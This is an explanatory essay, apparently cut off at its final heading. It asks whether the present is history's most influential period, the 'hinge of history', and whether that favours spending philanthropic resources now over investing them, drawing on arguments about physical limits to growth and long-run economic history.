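# Is the present an unusually pivotal period, and does that justify acting now rather than later?

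## What is claimed, and the decision that depends on it

The hinge of history hypothesis is the claim that the present is, or is very near, the most influential time there will ever be. The phrase comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. Most of those who have debated it since are philosophers and economists with ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good. Supporters point to nuclear weapons, to more powerful technologies that may arrive soon, and to an economy that has grown faster in the last two centuries than in any earlier period. Critics reply that human history may last another billion years, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if its most influential time were now.

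The answer affects whether someone who wants to do good with a sum of money should spend it now or invest it and leave a larger sum for successors to spend. Waiting means missing any opportunities that exist only now, while spending now leaves less money for any better ones that come later.

Most parties to the dispute start from longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists hold that people not yet born matter as much as people alive now, that there may be far more of them, and that present actions can affect how their lives go. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity is about two hundred thousand years old and that Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years more, which leaves room for millions of generations. This is why longtermists are interested in existential risk, the risk of human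 extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A permanent worldwide tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe, but a disaster that killed most people would not if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

Many people hold both longtermism and the hinge of history hypothesis. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill (2019) wrote that he had the impression many longtermists he knew would give the hypothesis a probability above 30%. He found the pairing odd because the two claims are so different. He thinks longtermism does not depend on the hypothesis, and gives three replies to the objection that at most times in history nobody could affect the distant future. With stakes this large, even a 0.1% chance of living at the hinge could be enough for long-run effects to dominate a decision. A time can also offer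 actions with lasting good effects without being the best time for them. And a longtermist who sees nothing useful to do today can invest so that someone can act at a better time.

### Where the claim came from

Parfit made the claim at least three times, and *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (MacAskill, 2020) collects the passages. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he wrote that the part of moral theory about future generations is the most important part, because "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". He used the phrase "hinge of history" in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), where he wrote that the world had never changed as fast and that people would soon have greater powers to transform themselves and their successors. If they acted wisely for a few centuries, he wrote, humanity would survive "its most dangerous and decisive period" and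 could then spread through the galaxy. In a talk at the Oxford Union in 2015, he thought it fairly likely that the observable universe contains no other intelligent beings. If so, he argued, only humans could begin a civilisation that fills a galaxy and lasts for billions of years, but they could destroy themselves first, so this may be the most critical period in the history of the universe.

As MacAskill observes, Parfit's published work asserts this without argument, while discussing other topics. The talk contains one short argument: an asteroid or some other disaster could end human history while everyone lives on a single planet, so the danger should fall once people have settled others. The remark about the pace of change in the 2011 passage could be the start of another argument, but Parfit does not explain why fast change should make a period decisive, and later writers have had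 to supply that step.

Between Parfit's two books, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1994) gave his reasons at more length in *Pale Blue Dot*. He imagined a sequence that might occur on many planets. Intelligent creatures discover science and soon build devices that can alter or ruin their world. Some civilisations limit the use of these devices and survive what Sagan called the "time of perils", while others perish. The term is now used for any limited period of high existential risk that is followed, if humanity survives it, by lasting low risk. Sagan thought that humans had entered such a period, and that the same technology had first allowed a species both to wipe itself out and to leave its planet. He estimated that a visitor arriving at a random time in Earth's history would have a less than 1 in 10 million chance of arriving in this period. Earth is 4.5 billion years old, so the figure corresponds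 to a window of about 450 years. Sagan concluded that "our leverage on the future is high just now".

Sagan also knew of an objection from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who had argued that people should assume they live somewhere in the broad middle of their species' history, since hardly anyone lives in an extraordinary time. From that assumption and the age of the species, Gott calculated that humanity would last at least another 12 years and at most another 8 million, with 97.5% confidence in each limit. Sagan answered that people know more about their situation than their species' age. They can now destroy the species or leave the planet, which no earlier generation could do, and both abilities affect how long humans will last. He thought the first made humanity's short-term prospects worse than Gott estimated and the second made its long-term prospects better.

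MacAskill believes that Sagan influenced Parfit. Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* appeared too late to have shaped Parfit's 1984 sentence, but Parfit's 2011 passage has the same outline as the book, with a few dangerous centuries followed by the settlement of the galaxy.

Ord developed that outline into a book-length argument. He calls the period "the precipice", dates its start to the first atomic bomb test in 1945, and estimates this century's existential risk at about one in six. In his dedication, he writes that the actions of the seven billion people now alive "may determine" the fate of the civilisation they inherited.

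Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, began a series of blog posts in July 2021 on the idea that this is the most important century for humanity. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, he argues that advanced AI could set off an explosion in productivity before 2100, that expansion through the galaxy could follow quickly, and that whoever ran that expansion might fix the values of the new settlements for billions of years. He admits that he doubted all this for many years, because a person who believes he lives at such a moment is more likely to be suffering from delusions of grandeur. He replies in part that slower forecasts also make the present look strange, since even a delay of 100,000 years before the expansion began would fill less than one pixel on a timeline of the galaxy. This supports the claim that our era is unusual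 but does little to show that this century is, and Karnofsky concedes that the slower forecast is less urgent for the present generation.

MacAskill makes the main sceptical case. He published it as a forum post in September 2019, as a working paper a year later, and in its final version as a chapter in a 2022 volume on Parfit's legacy. He concludes that the hypothesis, as he interprets it, is quite unlikely to be true, and that this supports investing over trying to do good immediately.

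### Unusual, dangerous, pivotal, influential

These writers make several different claims about the present, and it is easy to take evidence for one as support for another.

The present is unusual if it differs from most other times in some respect. World output grows by around 3.5% a year, faster than it did for most of history. Everyone now lives on the same planet, but most people who will ever live may be born after humanity has spread to others. Neither fact alone shows that the distant future depends heavily on what happens now.

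A dangerous period is one with a high risk of catastrophe, and its importance depends on what comes afterwards. If the risk stays high indefinitely, humanity probably has a short future whatever anyone does this century, so surviving the century gains less than it seems to. If the risk will be higher in some later century, that century may matter more. MacAskill adds that a danger nobody could reduce would be historically interesting but wouldn't help us decide what to do.

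A pivotal period is a time on which long-run outcomes depend unusually strongly, whether or not anyone alive then can know it. Influence is something else again: the influence of a time is the expected good that one unit of resources does if someone spends it directly at that time. ("Expected" means that each possible result counts in proportion to its probability.)

MacAskill argues that a time can be pivotal without being a good time to spend resources on improving the distant future. He imagines a hunter-gatherer who has the chance to shape the whole future of the human race but no way of finding this out. Giving this person extra resources to improve the distant future would do almost nothing in expectation, because they would have no idea what to spend them on. MacAskill's 2019 post gives a more realistic example, in which hunter-gatherers could contribute more to speeding up technology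 than people can now, but could not have known that innovation would benefit people many thousands of years later.

A person at a less pivotal time may still have more influence if they understand their situation better or if fewer people are alive. The twentieth century may have been more important than the seventeenth, but only a fifth as many people were alive in the seventeenth, so a single altruist might have been able to do more then. Influence here means what someone could do, whether or not they do it. A person who knew in 1910 what Hitler would become, and who could have talked him out of politics but chose not to, would count as highly influential.

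### Why the definition follows the choice between giving now and giving later

MacAskill defined the hinge of history in terms of expected good per unit of resources because he wanted a concept that bears on what an altruist should do with money today. He could instead have defined it by how much happens at a time, or how much changes as a result.

MacAskill starts from a presumption in favour of saving. If civilisation may last for billions of years, a delay of two centuries gives up only a tiny part of the future that one hopes to improve. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund becomes about 17,000 times as large in 200 years. If the return is one percentage point above the growth rate of the world economy, the fund's share of that economy grows sevenfold in that time. Other things being equal, giving later therefore does far more good. A difference between the opportunities at the two times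 could overturn this presumption, and MacAskill uses influence to measure that difference. In the model he borrows from the economist Philip Trammell, the good that a philanthropist does at a given time depends on how much they spend, how quickly the returns to extra spending diminish, and influence, which is a scale factor for how good the opportunities are.

The definition excludes the good that comes from investing, which for MacAskill includes spending time to increase the number of impartial altruists. Without this exclusion, there would always be a case for calling earlier people more influential, since they could pass on a larger sum to any later time with better opportunities. In the forum post, one time is more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources to a longtermist living at the first time than to one living at the second, on condition that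 they spend it on direct work.

A giver's knowledge matters in the same way as their opportunities. Suppose the right use of a unit of resources is worth 1 and the wrong use is worth nothing. If a giver today has a 60% chance of choosing the right use and some later giver would have an 80% chance, the unit has an expected value of 0.6 if used now and 0.8 if used later. The present giver should therefore pass it on, and should accept a loss of up to 0.2 in expected value to do so. The answer can also differ between people who live at the same time. A farmer in the Central African Republic may have no access to the opportunities that would make this century influential for a foundation in London.

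MacAskill's version of the hypothesis is that people today are "among the very most influential people ever", counting everyone still to be born and assuming that their number will be astronomical. "Very most" could be read as the top million. He deliberately makes this claim bolder than Parfit's, which is about the next few centuries, because the case for acting now holds only if present lifetimes are far more influential than the times that follow. If influence will peak later, a person deciding today has a reason to save, whether the peak is one century away or ten.

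MacAskill says that he is not interpreting Parfit. In a reply, *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) points out that MacAskill's wording assumes a vast future. Someone who knew that version to be true would know that humanity survives, and so would see no urgency in preventing its extinction. For Parfit, the hinge is the time when survival is in doubt. An argument against MacAskill's version may therefore not refute Parfit's. MacAskill suspects Parfit would have accepted that if civilisation survives the next few centuries, then people today are among the most influential who will ever live.

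### From economic growth to a decision about money

MacAskill rejects the hypothesis, but he thinks the strongest argument for an unusually influential present is the one from rapid economic and technological progress. Extended to a decision, the argument is that present growth cannot last, so this period is unusual, that being unusual in this way makes it influential, and that people who care about the long-run future should therefore use their resources now. Each of these three inferences needs its own support.

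Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, and MacAskill both argue that economic growth of a few percent a year cannot last, because after roughly ten thousand years the economy would be too large for the galaxy's atoms to support. The argument depends on an assumption about how much economic value people can get from a given amount of matter. It also does not establish whether growth will slow within decades or only after millennia.

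To conclude that the present is unusual, one has to show that the period of fast growth is short compared with all of human history, including the future. This assumes a long future of slower growth, which would not exist if civilisation ended in 300 years. The length of the period being called unusual also matters. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky reports a common reaction to the argument, which is that people can wait a few thousand years before worrying about a limit ten thousand years away. He replies that he tries to look at history as an observer billions of years old would, and to such an observer ten thousand years is brief. His reply supports the claim that this era is unusual, but it gives no reason to single out this century rather than any of the next fifty.

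An unusual period needs some mechanism to make it influential, and MacAskill offers one. If the fate of the future depends on how people handle certain inventions, then a period of fast technological progress moves through the possible inventions more quickly and is more likely to reach the critical ones. That would make the period pivotal. For it to be influential, people alive now must also be able to recognise the critical inventions and do something useful about them. The time of perils is one account of what could be at stake. Another is lock-in, a state in which values or institutions become fixed for a very long time. MacAskill associates this account with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expect AI that surpasses human intelligence to bring it about. Neither account depends on the growth argument, so a flaw in the premises about growth would not be enough to refute the hypothesis.

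Whether an altruist should spend now depends on how the present compares with every later time to which they could pass resources. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of MacAskill's chapter describes living at the hinge as a powerful reason to spend now, but the strength of that reason depends on how much more influential the present is than later times. At the same 5% return, ignoring diminishing returns and the chance of losing the fund, a unit spent today must do about 17,000 times as much good as a unit spent in 200 years for spending now to be better than waiting. The present could be the most influential time in history and still fall short of that ratio. But an altruist who has no way to keep a fund safe for 200 years may do best to spend now even if the most influential time is still to come.

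## Testing whether present growth can last

The argument that growth must end starts from compounding. An economy that grows 2% a year doubles about every 35 years, so it becomes roughly a thousand times as large in 350 years and a million times as large in 700. The matter and energy that people can reach do not multiply like this. If every unit of output takes at least some minimum amount of either, steady growth has to stop, and one can work out roughly when. Most of the dispute is about whether output has such a minimum.

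### Counting atoms

In *Limits to growth* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson imagined the world economy doubling about every 15 years for another 10,000 years. That is about 667 doublings, which multiply the economy by 10^200. Hanson counted roughly 10^70 atoms in the galaxy, which holds most of the mass within a million light years. Each atom would then have to support 10^130 economies of today's size. With about ten billion people alive now, that is equivalent to 10^140 people per atom at today's living standard, or one person 10^140 times as well off. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes this passage next to similar calculations for computation and energy.

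Doubling every 15 years means growing by 4.7% a year, which is faster than the world economy grows now. Karnofsky reruns the calculation at 2%, his guess at how fast the richest economies grow, leaving out catch-up growth in poorer countries. After 8,200 years the economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. He estimates the number of atoms in the galaxy by taking the highest estimate he found of its mass and treating all of it as hydrogen, the lightest atom. This gives a figure just under 10^70, which is almost certainly too high, yet each atom would still have to support several economies as large as today's. Looking beyond the galaxy would not help. Even counting all of the galaxy's atoms is generous, because most of its mass lies within about 129,000 light years and travellers limited by the speed of light could reach only a small part of it in 8,200 years.

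MacAskill's version of the calculation gives 10^19 present economies per atom after 10,000 years. Growth of 2% over that time multiplies the economy by 10^86, so his figure implies about 10^67 atoms. With 10^70 atoms, the answer would be 10^16. This thousandfold difference barely changes the date, because an economy growing at 2% multiplies by a thousand in 350 years. In general, the time to a limit is ln F / ln(1 + g), where g is the annual growth rate and F is the number of times larger the economy can become before reaching the limit. Because F is inside a logarithm, even large changes in the limit have little effect on the time, whereas halving the growth rate roughly doubles it. The table shows how many years it would take to reach one present-day world economy per atom.

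| Atoms available | Growth of 1% a year | Growth of 2% a year | Growth of 4.7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^57 (solar system) | 13,200 | 6,600 | 2,800 |
| 10^67 (implied by MacAskill's figure) | 15,500 | 7,800 | 3,300 |
| 10^70 (galaxy) | 16,200 | 8,100 | 3,500 |

At 2% annual growth, expanding from the solar system to the whole galaxy provides ten trillion times as many atoms but delays the limit by only 1,500 years. Halving the growth rate delays it by 8,000. The threshold of one present-sized economy per atom is arbitrary, but changing it also has little effect. If each atom could support a trillion such economies, growth would reach the limit about 1,400 years later.

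The limit on speed also means that new territory alone cannot sustain exponential growth for long. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, point out that a civilisation expanding at the speed of light gains access to matter in proportion to the cube of the time elapsed. After t years, its stock of matter therefore grows by about 3/t a year, which is 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.03% after ten thousand. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, work out how fast a civilisation that collects starlight must expand to sustain a given growth rate. To raise its energy supply by a fraction r each year, it must extend its radius by a fraction r/3. At 2% growth, the frontier would have to move at the speed of light once it was 150 light years away. After that, some of the growth would have to come from getting more out of each star or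 atom, and before long nearly all of it would.

### Counting energy

In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Thomas Murphy did a similar calculation for energy. People use about 18 terawatts, and this has grown by 2–3% a year over the past century. Murphy assumes 2.3% a year, which multiplies energy use by ten every century. At that rate, energy use would exceed all the sunlight that reaches Earth in just over 400 years and the Sun's entire output in about 1,300. It would exceed the output of all the stars in the galaxy 1,100 years after that, even though light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Halving the growth rate would roughly double these times. According to Nachtrieb and Smith, the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev calculated in 1964 that energy use growing by 1% a year would reach the Sun's output in 3,200 years.

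A new energy source would not remove the limit on Earth, because almost all the energy people use ends up as heat that the planet has to radiate into space. On Murphy's assumptions, the surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. He doesn't offer any of this as a forecast, because rising population and cheap fossil fuels drove the past trend and he expects neither to continue for centuries.

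The energy calculation gives much earlier dates than the atom calculation because its limits are much closer to present use. Present energy use is about one ten-thousandth of the sunlight reaching Earth, and the galaxy's stars give out about 2 × 10^24 times as much energy as people use. An economy that had grown 10^70-fold, to one present economy per atom, and ran on all that starlight would have to produce more than 10^45 times as much per unit of energy as today's economy does. The atom calculation allows for this improvement, while Murphy's extrapolation assumes that energy use itself keeps growing.

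For the same reason, a limit on energy use does not by itself limit gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what an economy produces. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025), a reply to Murphy, separates the two with an accounting identity. The growth rate of energy use equals population growth plus growth in income per person, minus growth in output per unit of energy. Between 1965 and 2020, population grew by 1.54% a year, income per person by 1.73% and output per unit of energy by 1.2%, so energy use grew by about 2.07% a year. If energy use had stayed flat while efficiency improved at the same pace, total output could still have grown by 1.2% a year.

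Small changes to these rates move the date a long way. Abbot and Malani replace Murphy's simple heat calculation with results from more detailed climate models and find that at his growth rate Earth would become uninhabitable in about 300 years. If population stops growing and the other two rates stay the same, energy use grows by only 0.53% a year and the date moves to 1,500 to 2,000 years from now. In their fuller models, where a larger population produces more inventions, waste heat either stops growth within a few hundred years or never does, depending on which plausible assumptions they use. They interpret "never" cautiously, as at least a thousand years. They also note that waste heat would no longer be a problem if people moved power generation or industry into space.

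Murphy argues separately that an end to growth in energy use would eventually end GDP growth too. Efficiency cannot improve for ever. Electric motors already turn 80–90% of their energy into motion, and the best lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum. Once energy use and efficiency both level off, growth has to come from activities that need few physical resources, such as counselling or trade in art. Suppose half the economy is physical when this happens and total output continues to grow tenfold each century. The physical part would fall to 5% of the economy after one century and 0.5% after two, so food, energy and materials would become almost free. Murphy finds this absurd, since everyone needs these things and the supply is fixed. One person could afford to buy them all and then raise the price. He concludes that the physical share must stop falling at some point,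 and that economic growth would probably end within a century of the end of physical growth.

This argument about prices is less secure than the physics. People need air more urgently than food, yet air is free because there is more of it than anyone wants. Food and energy would stay expensive only if the fixed supply fell short of what people wanted by then. That might happen if population or energy-intensive pastimes grow to use up whatever is available, but Murphy's calculation does not show that they will. In the scenario he considers more realistic, activities that need few resources level off at 75% of the economy, a figure he calls arbitrary.

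### Whether value needs matter

Economists have a standard reason to doubt that value per atom, or per unit of energy, has a limit. GDP multiplies the quantities of goods and services by their prices, so it measures what people will pay for things, not how much they weigh. Abbot and Malani cite television, which lets a play on one stage entertain far more people without using any more land.

Hanson did his atom calculation in reply to the economist Bryan Caplan, who had objected on Econlib in September 2009 to Hanson's earlier remark that familiar growth rates could not last another ten thousand years. "Economics is about value, not matter," Caplan wrote. He expected working virtual reality within a century and saw no reason why growth of 1%, or even 10%, could not continue for ever inside simulations, where everyone could preside over a private utopia. If computing power were scarce, the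 simulations could leave out microscopic detail that nobody would miss.

Caplan responded to Hanson's figures with a thought experiment in a further post on Econlib (2009). A universe contains one person and a very good virtual reality machine, in which whatever the person thinks comes true. Caplan asked why we shouldn't say that this person's standard of living is infinitely higher than ours, if they regard virtual goods as a good substitute for real ones. One of his readers answered that unlimited wishes need not add up to unlimited value. If people satisfy their most important wishes first, each later wish adds less, and the total may stay finite, just as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2.

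Hanson also doubted that virtual reality could be good enough, and he used a gamble to show how good it would have to be. Imagine someone living at subsistence level who values a standard of living by its square root, which is one way to represent caution about risk. They can either have today's average standard, about 20 times subsistence, for certain, or roll 69 ten-sided dice and get a standard 10^140 times subsistence only if every die shows a 1. The certain option is worth the square root of 20, or about 4.5. The gamble is worth 10^70 times a 10^-69 chance, or 10, so this person should roll the dice. Someone who would refuse the gamble, however good the simulation, doesn't regard any simulation as 10^140 times better than subsistence by this measure.

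Toby Ord replied to Hanson in a 2009 comment. Physicists conjecture that matter in a given region of space can take only finitely many distinguishable arrangements. If they are right, and each arrangement has a finite value, then some arrangement has the highest value. But this doesn't tell us how high that value is, or how fast it rises as the region grows. Ord added that some arrangements might have infinite value.

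Sandberg and Manheim try to rule out the infinite case. They argue that a value can affect a decision only if some physical being can represent it and compare it with other values, and that physical beings have finite brains in a finite reachable universe. If current physics is broadly right, value is therefore finite. This answers Ord's last point but not his question about how high the limit is. By their estimate, the space that people could reach in 100,000 years could store a number with 3 × 10^133 digits. Growth of 2% a year for that long would multiply the economy by 10^860, a number with only 861 digits. This limit on information is far too high to show that growth will end within 100,000 years.

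Their economic examples are more useful. They suppose that people instantly convert all the mass of the galaxy into human beings, each of whom produces a million dollars of value a year for 100,000 years. Compared with the present value of all human production, that is an average return of 0.08% a year. If each person instead produces 10^100 dollars a year, the return is 0.3%, or about 0.5% if they do it in 60,000 years. Even on that wild assumption, 2% growth could last 10,000 years but not 60,000. World output is about 10^14 dollars a year, and 10,000 years of 2% growth would multiply it by about 10^86, to the 10^100 dollars that one person is assumed to produce. The claim that 2% growth cannot last 10,000 years therefore depends on rejecting the assumption that one person could produce that much.

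The fullest answer to the view that economic value can grow without more matter is Karnofsky's *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. Karnofsky accepts that the view could be true. If someone discovered an experience for which the market would pay 10^85 dollars, or 10^71 times what the world now produces in a year, a single person having it would make the economy as large as several of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy. But he points out that, at that price, a person who was neutral about risk and valued their life at no more than a year of world output would gladly accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of the experience. If there were one such person for every atom in the galaxy and they all took the gamble, they would probably all die.

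Karnofsky also imagines a "perfect year", in which every second is as good as the best second of someone's life. He supposes, implausibly, that each of these seconds is worth as much as everything the world economy produces in a year. If every atom in the galaxy were a person having a perfect year, 2% growth would reach their combined value in about 9,150 years, by his calculation. (He counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this brings the date forward by only a century or so.) After another 1,200 years of growth, each atom would need to be a person whose year was 20 billion times better than the perfect one.

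Karnofsky says he never meant this as a mathematical proof and that such growth is possible in theory. He thinks it would require people to discover the basic principles of what they value and how to arrange matter to get the most of it. He expects that people with that knowledge would approach the limit quickly, rather than over thousands of years at a steady 2%. He also asks what positive reason there is to expect a two-century-old trend to last another hundred centuries.

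These examples make it very hard to believe that human lives could keep getting 2% better every year for 10,000 years. They apply to GDP only if GDP growth measures how much better people's lives are getting. Karnofsky assumes something close to this. He takes 2% growth to mean that whatever is valuable about the world's output grows by 2% each year, and he sets aside for now the possibility that measured growth is partly "fake".

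### What real GDP measures

Philip Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that real GDP, which adjusts for changes in prices, does not measure prosperity or the size of an economy in the way most people suppose. In a simple economy that consumes everything it produces, real GDP growth over a short period is the average growth rate of all goods, weighted by each good's share of total spending. If people spend 20% of their money on a good and its quantity rises by 1%, the good adds 0.2% to real GDP. Economists compare distant years by compounding these short-run growth rates, and the spending shares may change completely between those years.

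The result behaves like a real quantity if everyone has the same preferences and those preferences are homothetic, which implies that rich and poor people spend the same share of their budgets on each good. Neither condition holds, since a billionaire spends a much smaller share on basic food than a starving person does. Without them, real GDP can depend on the order in which changes happen as well as on what people end up with.

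In one of Trammell's examples, an economy produces only food, and the quantity grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet. Once there are many performances, their number grows by 1% a year. People have as much food as they would have had anyway, plus music, so they are better off. But as food becomes plentiful, they care less about having more of it and spend a growing share of their money on music. Real GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%. If the quartets later disappear, people have exactly as much food as if quartets had never been invented, but measured real GDP is lower than it would have been in that case.

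Another of Trammell's examples shows how technology can advance explosively while growth stays constant. He compares it to the market for books. Anyone can now read the *Canterbury Tales* online for free, so the supply is effectively unlimited, and people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. In the model there is an endless series of goods, and good number n becomes free and unlimited at time n. Before then, the amount of it that people can make with given resources is proportional to 1/(n − t), so production gets easier at an ever faster rate. At any moment people spend money only on goods that will become free within the next unit of time. If i is the time remaining, each such good has a spending weight of −4i ln(i) and a growth rate of −1/(i ln(i)), so the product is 4 for every good. A good that is about to become free grows enormously fast but accounts for almost none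 of the spending. Real GDP therefore grows at a constant 400% per unit of time for ever. The 400% figure depends on the numbers Trammell chose, but growth would be constant with other numbers too.

He suggests that a process roughly like this may help explain why growth in the leading economies has been so steady for so long. Faster technological progress could even lower measured growth, if it went mainly into inventing new goods. Suppose researchers who focus on one good can raise its output by 5% a year, and that what they learn about one good doesn't help with another. If they divide their time equally between n goods, the output of each good grows by only (5/n)% a year, and so does real GDP, even though people may prefer the greater variety.

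This weakens the atom calculation when applied to GDP as statisticians measure it. In the books model, each good can add only a limited amount to a person's wellbeing, and total wellbeing rises linearly while GDP grows exponentially. By the time GDP reached 10^200 times its original level, nobody would be close to 10^140 times better off, and no atom would have to support 10^130 economies in any meaningful sense. The string quartet example also implies that real GDP has no strict physical ceiling. If introducing and then removing a good can leave the index lower even though consumption ends where it began, reversing the sequence can leave it higher. In principle, an economy could repeat the reversed cycle and raise its real GDP without limit, while consumption returned to its starting point each time.

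Caplan claimed that people's lives could keep getting better without more matter, but these examples show only that a statistic could keep rising. Karnofsky can still say that he means growth in what is actually valuable, though the 2% he projects forward is a GDP figure. To argue that the present is exceptional because value is growing at a rate that cannot last, he would need evidence that value itself is now growing by about 2% a year, and GDP statistics do not provide it.

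Trammell recommends different measures for different questions. He suggests energy consumption, the quantity in Murphy's calculation, for measuring how quickly people are using up the universe's resources.

### How much the limits establish

The claim about physical resources is the most secure. Energy use cannot grow by 2% or more a year for more than a few thousand years, or more than a few centuries if people stay on Earth. The value people get from their lives probably cannot grow at 2% a year for 10,000 years, though this is unproven. Nobody has shown that measured real GDP cannot grow at that rate for that long.

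All of these are outer limits, which would hold whether growth first slowed, accelerated or collapsed. Caplan made a similar point about population in a later post on Econlib. He agreed with Hanson that the number of flesh-and-blood people cannot keep doubling without eventually reducing income per person. But he argued it was just as true that population growth "has to stop sometime" when there were only 10,000 people, and the stopping point was then a very long way off. Sandberg and Manheim likewise think that exponential growth must give way to slower growth, but not necessarily soon.

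Karnofsky infers from the 8,200-year figure that this century will probably be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing of all time. More centuries could grow this fast only if the economy also shrank in many others. If he is right that value per atom has a limit, centuries like this one will be rare in a long future. But someone in the year 5000, after three thousand more years of 2% growth, could make the same calculation and find about 5,200 years left.

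## Judging whether growth will slow, accelerate or collapse

Karnofsky considers three possibilities if growth of a few percent a year cannot last. In stagnation, growth slows and eventually stops. In an explosion, it speeds up until the economy reaches a physical limit. In a collapse, a catastrophe either wipes out humanity or does so much damage that the economy never regains today's level of growth. He does not think stagnation is the most likely, because growth has tended to speed up over thousands of years.

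How unusual the present is depends partly on whether growth slows, accelerates or collapses. If growth explodes within the next few decades, this could be the fastest-growing century in history by a wide margin. If growth is already slowing, the fastest years may be behind us.

### Extrapolating twelve thousand years of growth

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) is the most careful attempt to project the long-run record forward. Roodman compiled estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The series starts at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, based on four million people living at a subsistence income of $400 each. It ends at $74 trillion, twice the figure for 2000. Growth in the Middle Ages was far too slow for output to double in 19 years, and the earliest doublings probably took millennia.

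Exponential growth has a fixed doubling time, so it does not describe this record. Roodman lets the growth rate depend on the size of the economy: g = s·y^B, where g is the growth rate, y is world output and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, the economy grows faster as it gets larger. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Roodman puts B at about 0.55. Each doubling of the economy then raises its growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling takes 68% as long. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes 14 and the one after that 9, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 63 years. The formula therefore gives infinite output at a finite date, which economists call a singularity.

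For Roodman's fitted curve, that date is 2047. It puts output at $500 trillion in 2037, $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046 and $1.9 quintillion eleven months later. He also built a version with random shocks, such as plagues and wars, and used it to simulate 10,000 histories. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. Starting from 2019, the median year of explosion was again 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance of no explosion ever was 1 in 10^69. That probability holds only if the model has the right form, which is the main thing in doubt.

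There is also a theoretical reason to expect acceleration. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. If investing those 4 units of output then raises each input by 4, from 2 to 6, output rises to 36, and a generation later to 1,764. The standard growth model, developed by the economist Robert Solow, avoids this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much people invest in it. Roodman finds that assumption implausible, since richer societies invest more in research.

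He does not expect output to become infinite, because the time new inventions take to spread would be enough to keep it finite. He thinks the infinity shows that the model stops working at some point, and that the economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and projected that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. But population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

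World output has fallen behind Roodman's curve as well. By his figures, the curve's growth rate is roughly 1.8 divided by the number of years left until 2047. That gives about 6% for 2019 and 8.5% for 2026, compared with actual growth of around 3.5%. Roodman noticed that growth since 1990 had been slower and steadier than his model predicted, but could not tell whether this was permanent or a pause lasting a century or so. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2026) still gives 2047 as the median. He contrasts this with a more conventional forecast of 2.5% a year or less, based on slowing population growth and the end of catch-up growth in poorer countries.

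### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

Hanson (2000) had drawn a different picture from the same kind of evidence. Writing when American share prices were very high, he asked whether economic history over a much longer period than the last century could justify investors' optimism. He described that history as a series of growth modes, each with a roughly constant doubling time and each much faster than the one before. Foraging gave way to farming about 11,000 years ago, and farming to industry about 250 years ago. Hanson calculated that if the next transition resembles the earlier ones, it should come within about seventy years, and the economy should then double every 7 to 16 days. The Center on Long-Term Risk quotes this forecast, which is very precise for one based on so few transitions.

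One of Roodman's own tests suggests that growth accelerated in jumps. He fitted his model only to data up to 1700 and used it to predict output in 1820. Actual output was at the 95th percentile of the predictions. When he repeated this for 1870 and 1913, using all the data from before each date, output was again above the 90th percentile. The nineteenth century therefore seems to have been a break with the past rather than a random fluctuation around a smooth trend.

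Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that the early data are too poor to support a smooth trend. He examined the claim that growth rates rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century, an influential version of which comes from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all go back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The best of the archaeological datasets he looked at fit the claim slightly poorly. He concludes that growth certainly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that a one-off transition explains this at least as well as a long acceleration.

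The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted part of this in the comments on Garfinkel's review. Growth seems to have been faster between the years 1 and 1500 than in the preceding ten thousand years, but a 50% error in the estimated population for the year 1 would be enough to erase this difference, and the real error could easily be larger. He still preferred continuous acceleration, because a model with three separate growth rates has more parameters to adjust and, he thought, fits the reliable data, from 1500 onwards, very badly. Roodman added in his reply that Garfinkel mostly tests whether B equals 1, but any B above zero leads to a singularity, so rejecting strict proportionality does not rule out acceleration.

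The historical record is therefore weaker evidence about future growth than the fitted curves suggest. Growth has accelerated at least once, and very sharply, but we can't tell from the record whether it will do so again. Hanson takes past jumps as a reason to expect another, while Roodman puts "significant weight" on all of them being in the past. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration. A forecast has to depend more on what caused growth to speed up and whether that cause still operates.

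### Why growth may slow

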